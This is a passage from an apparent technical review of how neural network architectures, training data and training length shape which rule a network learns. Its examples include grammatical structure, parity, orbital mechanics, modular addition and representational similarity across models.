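Only one of the designs preferred structure on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. It combined words along the branches of each sentence's correct grammatical tree, which the researchers supplied. The same design scored 5% and 7% when its trees always branched to the right, whatever the grammar. Marking the correct structure with brackets was not enough for an ordinary GRU, which scored 35% and 0%. The tree network could still learn the word-order rule, and it chose the right first word every time when the training questions clearly followed that rule.

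These results fit the earlier point about reference machines. "Move the first auxiliary" is a short rule for a learner that treats a sentence as a list of words, but "move the auxiliary nearest the top" is about as short for a learner that already has the tree. Supplying the tree changes which rule is simple, much as adding the word "grue" to a language does.

### Longer training and different sentences

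Later researchers repeated the experiment with transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. A transformer uses attention to relate all the words it has read to one another, without having to pass everything through a single running memory. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) reports that an earlier study found that transformers also followed word order.

Training transformers for longer changed that finding. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports that this raised the average score for the structure rule to 80% across seeds, on data sets where earlier work had found less than 20%. Some seeds gave nearly perfect scores. The improvement came long after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had levelled off, so a researcher who stopped at that point would have concluded that transformers tend to learn the word-order rule.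 Scores also first rose and then fell as the networks became deeper.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the training sentences but kept the transformer and the length of training fixed. All the training questions fitted both rules. Some training sets also contained statements that the network only had to copy. In one set, these statements were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." In another, they were right-branching, with any such clause at the end. A third set had no statements.

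The researchers trained networks from the same 50 seeds on each set. Every network answered all the familiar kinds of question correctly. No network learned the structure rule when the set had no centre-embedded statements, but most did when it included them. On the tense task, most networks scored below chance on right-branching test sentences when only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded. Most learned the structure rule once that share reached 50%.

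Qin and colleagues suggest that the copied statements matter because the network has to predict each successive word in them. In a right-branching statement, nearby words are usually enough to find a verb's subject. In a centre-embedded one, the network has to keep track of two subjects and two verbs, and a tree does this more efficiently than a list of word sequences. If that is correct, the copied statements already call for a tree, and the structure rule for questions adds little to the total description length. The shortest description of the whole training set can therefore contain a rule that would not be the shortest for the questions alone.

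However, such statements are not enough for every architecture. McCoy and colleagues had their recurrent networks copy statements with a clause after the subject, and most still followed word order. The transformers were trained longer and differently, so this comparison does not prove that architecture caused the difference.

Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, using 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements in each training set. They measured how much each network's score on the held-out questions changed, on average, from one checkpoint to the next, with checkpoints every 2,000 training steps. A network that scored 20%, 80% and 30% in succession would have an average change of 55 percentage points. The networks with stable scores always ended at 100% or 0%. When a tenth of the statements were right-branching, the random seed affected whether a network settled on the structure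 rule, settled on the word-order rule, or kept switching between them. If half the stable networks learned each rule, two picked at random would have about a 50% chance of disagreeing on every held-out question, although both would answer the familiar ones perfectly.

The variety of the sentences had a separate effect. Networks trained on few distinct grammatical trees tended to memorise particular sentence patterns, so they followed neither rule reliably.

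### Transformers, LSTMs and parity

Simplicity is easier to compare between functions of 0s and 1s than between grammatical rules. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure called sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random digit of a random input changes the output. Parity has a sensitivity of 1, the highest possible, because any flip changes its output. A sparse parity that depends on four of 40 digits has a sensitivity of 4/40, or 0.1. Most functions have a sensitivity close to 0.5.

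Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 digits, each labelled by a coin toss. There was no correct rule to find, and the labels left open the answers for about a trillion other strings. Both architectures learned all 1,000 labels, but the transformers consistently arrived at functions with lower sensitivity, so the two architectures favoured different functions among those that fit the labels equally well.

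A second experiment used labels that followed a rule, with 30,000 training strings.

| Rule | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 digits | Struggled even to fit the training data | Learned the rule easily |
| Parity of four of the 40 digits | Learned the rule | Fitted the training data but guessed at chance on new strings |

An LSTM can compute full parity by storing one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. For the sparse version, it must also track which positions count. A transformer can attend directly to the four positions but has difficulty combining all 40. Each architecture thus learned the rule that suits its basic operations.

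Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that a preference for low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parity. Both architectures learned both rules when the strings had 20 digits. They also performed alike on strings of varying length, and transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions when classifying the sentiment of real reviews. The contrast between the architectures is clear for long strings of fixed length but may not carry over to ordinary language.

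Transformers also learned the true rule for sparse parity when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Some of them memorised the wrong labels too, but only after very long training. The LSTMs memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, compared the same architectures on a different kind of noise. They computed each label from the original string and then flipped some of the string's digits at random. This input noise can make a rule other than the true one the best predictor of the training labels. Suppose the true rule outputs 1 only when both of two digits are 1, and noise flips each digit with probability 0.3. A learner who sees two 1s can be only 49% sure (0.7 × 0.7) that both digits were originally 1, so the better guess is 0. On noisy strings, always answering 0 is wrong 25% of the time, and the true rule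 is wrong 25.5% of the time. On clean strings, the true rule is never wrong, while always answering 0 is still wrong 25% of the time.

For parity and the majority of an odd number of digits, the true rule is also the best predictor from noisy inputs. Transformers did well on these functions. On three majority tasks with modest noise, the median transformer outperformed the best of 300 LSTMs. But Peters and colleagues also tried 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few digits. On these, transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, but usually failed to learn the true rule when a simpler rule was the best predictor.

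To test whether a preference for simple functions caused the failure, Peters and colleagues looked for a true rule and a simpler rival that were almost equally accurate on noisy data. Their true rule outputs 1 when three or four of eight relevant digits are 1. When each digit is flipped with probability 0.2, the best predictor is the rival, which outputs 1 when two, three or four of the digits are 1. By direct calculation, it is only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the true rule. The rival is simpler in that an input has on average 2.6 digits that would change the rival's output if flipped, compared with 3.5 for the true rule.

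Transformers moved towards the simpler rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but they memorised the training strings instead. When Peters and colleagues trained transformers with an added reward for sensitivity, some learned the true rule, though only if the reward had about the right strength. This supports their explanation, because the reward changes the bias but not the data. However, the simpler rule was also slightly more accurate on the noisy data, so the two rules were not exactly tied, and a learner with no preference for simplicity might eventually choose the simpler rule too. Input noise also has to be fairly heavy to matter, since the true rule usually remained the best predictor at flip rates below about 10%.

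*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) extended this work by comparing transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks. The target was a parity in which half the digits counted. Both kinds of network learned a 16-digit version from 8,000 examples. There are 65,536 such strings, so at least 2<sup>57,536</sup> functions fitted the training data, yet both learned the same one. This shows that high sensitivity does not always stop a network from finding a parity, at least when the strings are short.

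The architectures differed more when the task was harder. Transformers were better at ignoring wrong labels, and MLPs were better at learning long parities from plenty of clean data. In one set of experiments, five short features each matched the label 60% of the time, and one longer feature always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both architectures had trouble using the reliable feature once it had ten or more digits, unless the five weak features were very short. Training on new examples at every step helped the MLPs but often made the transformers worse.

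Some of this reflects the length of training. After 10,000 steps on 18-digit strings, a transformer classified 76% of new strings correctly when trained on 8,000 examples, but only 50% when trained on 80,000. With the larger set, it had hardly begun to learn, getting only 51% of its training examples right. After 100,000 steps on that set, it had learned the rule perfectly. Paren therefore describes the problem as slow training and does not claim that more data make the best achievable result worse.

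### Colour, texture and shape

Ordinary photographs also fit two rules, because an animal's shape and the texture of its coat usually indicate the same answer. In a 2019 paper, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated these cues with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly named the animal by its shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly went by texture. The same architecture favoured shape after training on photographs repainted so that texture no longer identified the object. So the preference for texture depended on the training pictures as well as the architecture.

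The amount of data can also change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when the change will happen from the length of a two-part message. The first part describes a rule, and the second gives the information needed to correct the rule's predictions of the training labels. For N examples, the expected total length is

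$$\text{total bits} = L + cN$$

where L is the length of the rule and c is the average number of bits per label that remain once the rule is known. A simple but unreliable rule has a small L and a large c. It gives the shorter message when there are few examples, and a more complex, reliable rule takes over when there are many.

Suppose a network could classify images by colour, by shape or by hidden watermarks. With invented numbers, the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.8 bits of uncertainty per label. The shape rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2, and the watermark rule takes 3,000 bits and leaves 0.1.

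| Training images | Colour rule | Shape rule | Watermark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 bits | 1,100 bits | 3,050 bits |
| 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 3,150 |
| 5,000 | 4,100 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 20,000 | 16,100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 50,000 | 40,100 | 11,000 | 8,000 |

Colour gives the shortest message up to 1,500 images, shape from there to 20,000, and the watermarks beyond that. The switch from a rule with length L<sub>1</sub> and cost c<sub>1</sub> to one with length L<sub>2</sub> and cost c<sub>2</sub> comes at

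$$N = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{c_1 - c_2}$$

If both rules fit every training example equally well, as in the experiments on English questions, c<sub>1</sub> equals c<sub>2</sub>, so the simpler rule remains favored and the switch never happens.

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always matched the label and its colour matched it 75% of the time. In another, shape disagreed with the label in 15% of images, and colour alone didn't help predict it. However, colour indicated opposite labels in two groups of images, and a column of black and white pixels in each image identified its group. A network that memorised up to 100 pixel patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label.

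The networks switched features at about the predicted amounts of data. Across many versions of the task, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The switch was more gradual than the theory implies, probably because a network can rely partly on both features for a while. In the second version, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, so a network trained on fewer images could do better than one trained on more when the pixel patterns stopped being reliable.

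The researchers measured L by training the same kind of network on one feature at a time and adding up the extra bits it needed for new labels before it had fully learned the feature. A feature therefore counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, which limits what the experiment can show about simplicity in general. The experiment does show that the speed at which a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. Another architecture could learn the features at different speeds, which would change the predicted switching points.

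### Separating architecture from the other causes

A difference between two networks is clear evidence about architecture only if both had the same data and comparable training, and the researchers tried enough random seeds. The studies vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Does it isolate architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Memory type, attention, trees and seed | Largely, for small changes such as the limit on memory values |
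| *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* | Length of training and number of layers | Only for the number of layers |
| Qin and colleagues | Training sentences and seed | No, one architecture for each task |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Transformer or LSTM | Yes, for the two designs as wholes |
| Peters and colleagues | Transformer or LSTM, input noise and a reward for sensitivity | Yes, for the two designs as wholes |
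| Paren | Transformer or MLP, data and length of training | No |
| Marty and colleagues | Amount of data and reliability of features | No, one architecture |

The limit on memory values gives the cleanest comparison, because it changes a single operation and each version was run with 100 seeds. But McCoy and colleagues found that the learning rate and memory size also seemed to affect which rule the network learned, so the result might differ under other settings. The comparisons of transformers with LSTMs address this by searching over many settings for each architecture. They are good evidence that the two designs have different biases, but the designs differ in so many ways that the experiments can't show which part is responsible.

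Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the corresponding MLPs. They also used a different learning rate, along with dropout and weight decay, two techniques for reducing memorisation that the MLPs did not use. Since those techniques could make a network better at ignoring wrong labels, the contrast may be due as much to them as to attention. Paren acknowledges that the results reflect these choices as well as the architecture.

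Even two networks built around the same transformer can have different biases. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compares two such forecasting models, Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, which have similar sizes and training data. Chronos turns each reading into something like a word, while Chronos-Bolt usually takes in 16 readings at a time as continuous numbers. In tests, a version of Chronos-Bolt that read 16 at a time missed rapid oscillations that a version reading one at a time could follow. The models also learn from different measures of error, which keeps Chronos-Bolt's forecasts closer to the average of the possible outcomes. The study did not use training data that fit two rules.

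## Equally accurate networks examined from the inside

When networks learn different rules from ambiguous data, researchers can tell them apart by their answers to new questions. But networks that give the same answers to every question can still calculate them from different quantities. To detect this, researchers have to look inside the networks or train them further on another task.

### A network that predicts orbits

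Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force. For a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, both accounts give the same positions, but only Newton's gives the force.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions well has learned anything like Newton's account. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems of up to ten planets. The network read the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

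### The inductive bias probe

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine where they go next. Vafa and colleagues call these quantities the state. Their test, the inductive bias probe, measures whether a network relies on the state when it has to generalise from a few examples of a new task:

1. The researchers invent 100 small tasks. Each has 100 examples, and the correct output is always a weighted sum of the quantities in the state.
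2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means that they continue its training on those examples.
3. They give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record the outputs.
4. For each pair of orbits, they measure how similar the copies' outputs are.
5. They repeat the comparison with an oracle, a simple model that learns the same tasks but receives the true state as its input.

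Many functions fit the same hundred examples, so the probe measures what the network's choice among them depends on, not whether each output is correct. If the choice depends on the state, the network should give similar outputs for two orbits whenever the oracle does. Instead, the network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

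As a small example of the probe, suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to the third position. Each task labels every position 0 or 1 by a coin toss. A network that relies on position should give those two sequences the same label in every task, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions.

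Vafa and colleagues scored both properties, with 1 for perfect and 0 for uninformative. They did the same for the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. In the table, "trained" networks had learned to predict the next move before starting the small tasks, and "untrained" ones started the tasks from random weights.

| Network | Line: same state, same output | Line: different states, different outputs | Othello: same state, same output | Othello: different states, different outputs |
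|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Untrained LSTM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both trained networks chose legal Othello moves more than 99% of the time, but by this measure, learning to predict moves did not make the transformer rely any more on the board.

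Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at separating boards that allow the same moves and 0.63 at separating boards that allow different ones, which fits this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

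### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit network to predict forces. When they supplied 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and took five random samples of its predictions, which they called galaxies. They ran symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on each sample. In the formulas, r is the distance between the planet and its sun, and m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses.

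| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m<sub>2</sub>) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m<sub>1</sub>) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>m<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. With an oracle that received the true state, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the method can work. But the search has to return some formula, even when the predictions are irregular. The changing formulas are therefore good evidence that the network's force predictions follow no single simple law, but weak evidence that the network contains five different laws.

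The test also depends on a planet's mass, which a network hardly needs to predict positions. If one planet is twice as heavy as another on the same orbit, the force on it is twice as large, but both follow almost the same path because the sun is so much heavier than either. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal the masses. It did no better on the probe, and the search returned a force proportional to m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>.

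### Missing or unused

A network might fail the probe because it contains nothing like the state, or because fine-tuning on a few examples finds an easier way to produce the answers. Several of Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that the second explanation is often at least partly right.

An LSTM's only record of earlier moves is its memory. Two Othello boards can allow the same moves now and different ones a turn later, so an LSTM that keeps making legal moves must distinguish many such boards in its memory. The trained LSTM made a legal move 99.6% of the time but scored only 0.52 at separating boards with the same legal moves. Its memory probably held distinctions that fine-tuning did not use.

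The transformer's performance on larger tasks supports the same conclusion. The trained transformer's probe scores were no better than the untrained one's, but after fine-tuning it was 95.6% accurate at identifying which colour had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores did better on such tasks, but they report the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks. The sizes match the published ones, but the minus signs mean that networks with better combined scores did worse.

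Large language models are an even clearer case, because their training text contains Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's full path and ten of its 450 force values, without saying the numbers were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the rest were poor. The models' failure to apply the law here can't mean that they had never acquired it.

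So a failed probe is good evidence that a network doesn't generalise from the state by default, which is what Vafa and colleagues mainly claim, but much weaker evidence that the state is absent. They chose this test because the usual alternative, reading a quantity off the network's internal activity, can recover a quantity that the network doesn't use.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so nothing told the network at the start that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the network's codes for the bins had an R² of only 0.86. A network with a poor map of space will struggle to calculate a force that depends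 on distance. (Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store positions in a less direct form, and its accurate forecasts suggest that it does.)

They tried three added biases on simpler data, in which a single planet orbits a fixed sun. The first was spatial smoothness, which they added by using fewer bins or by giving the network the coordinates as continuous numbers. With continuous numbers, small errors grew quickly when the network forecast from its own forecasts, and the predicted planet could end up in the sun or fly off to infinity. They addressed this with the second bias, stability, by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, networks using continuous numbers forecast better than networks using bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

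The third bias was temporal locality, which limits how many past positions the network can see. Newton's law needs only two. If a planet's acceleration is a and the time step is Δt, then

$$\text{next position} \approx 2 \times \text{current position} - \text{previous position} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Suppose the planet is now at (1, 0), was at (0.98, −0.20) one step ago, and the time step is 0.2. In units where the sun's pull at distance 1 causes an acceleration of 1, the acceleration a is (−1, 0). The formula gives (2 − 0.98 − 0.04, 0.20), or (0.98, 0.20), which matches the next point on a circular orbit to two decimal places.

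Liu and colleagues trained networks that saw different numbers of past positions and measured how accurately they could read two sets of quantities from each network's internal activity. One set describes the ellipse, including its length and width, and the other is the force's size and components.

| Positions visible | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
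| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

When the network was given a long history of positions, it seemed to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would. It seemed to calculate a force instead when it was given only two positions. The shift from one method to the other was gradual as the history got shorter.

The long history also gave more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise, so these two networks were not exactly tied. Two positions were enough partly because every simulated sun had the same mass. They give a planet's location and velocity but not the sun's mass, so a network would need a third position if that mass varied between systems, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' main experiment.

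An R² of 0.999 shows that the force is easy to read off from the network, but not that the forecast depends on it. A stronger test would be to change the encoded force inside the network and check whether the forecast changes to match. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the original binned coordinates but also trained a transformer to output angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts, even though that output isn't used to make them. But they found that more accurate physical readouts don't automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

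### Clocks and pizzas

With orbits, there is some doubt about whether two networks predict equally well everywhere. Modular addition, which is adding on a clock face, removes that doubt. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies a version where the clock has 59 numbers. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions, so any two networks that answer all of them correctly can't be told apart by their answers.

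The networks often learned to place the numbers around a circle. On a clock with 12 numbers, for example, 0 is at 0° and each following number is 30° further round. The correct answer to 10 + 3 is 1, at 30°.

The clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, and their sum of 390° is the same direction as 30°. A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to multiply them:

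$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 30°.

The pizza algorithm starts with the midpoint between the two numbers, which is (0.25, 0.07) and lies at 15°. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network therefore only has to identify the line nearest the midpoint, as if the disc were a pizza cut into slices. It can do this without multiplication by using absolute values, which ReLU units calculate easily.

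The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network's stayed at 100%.

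A pizza network should also be less confident in the correct answer when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while a clock network should not. The pizza algorithm's formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock algorithm's formula.

Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm to the other by adjusting a setting that ranged from uniform attention, which treats both numbers alike, to ordinary learned attention. Low settings favoured the pizza algorithm and high settings favoured the clock, and wider networks needed a higher setting to switch to the clock. Their explanation is that attention can multiply, while the network's other layers are better suited to absolute values. If that is right, each design favours the procedure that suits its basic operations, as with parity.

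But these two algorithms don't cover all the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and among transformers with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study.

### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

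Since 59 is a prime number, it can't be split into smaller factors like this. A network can use circles as approximate tests instead. A circle of frequency f moves f places round for each step from one number to the next. In McCracken and colleagues' simplified model, an answer that is wrong by e scores cos(2πfe/59) on that circle, and the correct answer scores 1. The circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. An answer that is wrong by 7 gets these scores:

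| Frequency | Correct answer | Wrong by 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.62 |
| 44 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Total | 3 | 0.56 |

The first circle barely separates the two answers, but the three together separate them easily. McCracken and colleagues prove that, in this model, the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to separate the correct answer clearly from all the others grows only logarithmically with the size of the clock. The number of frequencies grew at about this rate in clock networks, pizza networks and plain layered networks. When the clock had 66 numbers, all the designs favoured frequencies that divide 66 exactly, as the theorem would suggest.

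In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the clock algorithm doesn't occur in ordinary training at all. They examined the signals that reach the first layer of units after attention. Each unit mostly receives one wave that depends on the first number, a, plus one that depends on the second, b:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi')$$

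θ<sub>a</sub> and θ<sub>b</sub> are the two numbers' angles on the circle, and φ and φ′ are shifts the unit has learned. If the two shifts are equal in every unit, all the signals are combinations of two quantities, cos θ<sub>a</sub> + cos θ<sub>b</sub> and sin θ<sub>a</sub> + sin θ<sub>b</sub>. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the signals form the pizza's disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the signals preserve each number's position separately and form a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut.

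Across hundreds of networks, both those with uniform attention and those with learned attention had nearly equal shifts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined one pizza network and one clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, a flat disc accounted for over 99% of the variation in a group of units. Only plain networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus.

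This is strong evidence against Zhong and colleagues' explanation of how the clock network works, at least in its first layer. But it doesn't by itself explain why that network kept perfect accuracy with three circles while the pizza network did not. Two networks could start from the same disc and process it differently afterwards.

### Levels of description

The number of ontologies among these networks depends on how finely one describes them.

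| Level of description | Uniform and learned attention compared |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 questions | Same |
| Abstract algorithm | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Signals reaching the first layer | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Effect of distance on confidence | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Individual weights | Different, even between two random seeds |

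McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connections one layer of neighbours at a time. Programmers can write it with different data structures, and the resulting machine code may look quite different, but they still call it the same algorithm.

However, a coarse enough description fits every network that gives the right answers, while a detailed enough one fits only a single network. The claim that networks converge on a description is therefore informative only if a network could answer every question correctly without fitting it. The abstract algorithm meets this condition, because a network could in principle store all 3,481 answers in a table without using any frequencies.

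We can also compare mechanisms by asking whether each can be translated into the other. The torus determines the disc, because the positions of both numbers give their midpoint. The reverse isn't quite true, because the disc loses the order of the two numbers and, when they are exactly opposite, nearly everything else about them. The translation works fully in only one direction, as with Bob's coin bias and Carol's median. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a simplified version of the torus and count this as agreement, but someone who required translation in both directions would count two ontologies.

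The appropriate level of description also depends on what one wants to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to explain why all these networks give the right answers. To predict which sums a network will get wrong after losing some of its circles, one has to know how it processes the signals from the remaining circles. Such damage provides a new kind of observation, which can distinguish two networks that always give the same answers when intact.

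## Comparing the representations of large trained models

The networks that learned modular addition were small enough for researchers to reverse-engineer. With large models, researchers more often compare representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode a model's inputs. They give two models the same inputs and check whether the models encode them in similar ways.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows of events in the world.

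Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training data and objectives. The models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions tended to resemble the vision models' representations of the pictures.

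Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten, so models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger models are also more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Finally, two large models could compute the same function in different and needlessly complicated ways, but a bias towards simplicity would discourage this. They suppose that this bias gets stronger as models grow. It would make models converge only if their biases favoured similar kinds of simplicity and one solution was clearly the simplest.

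### Two similarity scores

Huh and colleagues mainly used a nearest-neighbour score. Suppose two models each encode five pictures as positions on a line. For each picture, we find its two nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear in both pairs.

| Picture | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog, horse | Horse, dog | 2 |
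| Dog | 1 | 5 | Cat, horse | Bus, car | 0 |
| Horse | 3 | 1 | Dog, cat | Cat, dog | 2 |
| Car | 10 | 8 | Bus, horse | Bus, dog | 1 |
| Bus | 12 | 7 | Car, horse | Car, dog | 1 |

The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.6. This is barely above the 0.5 expected from picking each picture's two neighbours at random from the other four.

The highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, meaning that the pair shared about 1.6 neighbours in ten. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and complete agreement is noise or a major difference. Some of it probably reflects what captions leave out, since more detailed captions gave higher scores.

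Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also uses distances. After subtracting each model's average representation, let K<sub>ij</sub> be the inner product of the first model's representations of inputs i and j, and L<sub>ij</sub> the same for the second model. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA equals 1 when the two tables of inner products are proportional. In the example, it is 0.65, the squared correlation between the two sets of positions. Moving the car and bus to 1,000 and 1,002 in model A would raise CKA to 0.71 but leave the nearest-neighbour score at 0.6.

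### How much similarity arises by chance

Both scores can be above zero for unrelated models, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA is inflated much more. If two models represent each of n inputs by an independent random list of d numbers, a rough calculation gives a CKA of d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for lists of 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for lists of 8,192. Larger models usually have longer lists, so CKA can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common.

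Deeper models are also more likely to appear similar by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models require 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models require 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures many times and finding the best match between layers each time. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real scores so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.25.

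They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of points fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

After correction, the trend for nearest neighbours remained, while the trends for overall geometry mostly disappeared. Even CKA restricted to nearby points showed no alignment. As models become more capable, their representations thus become more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

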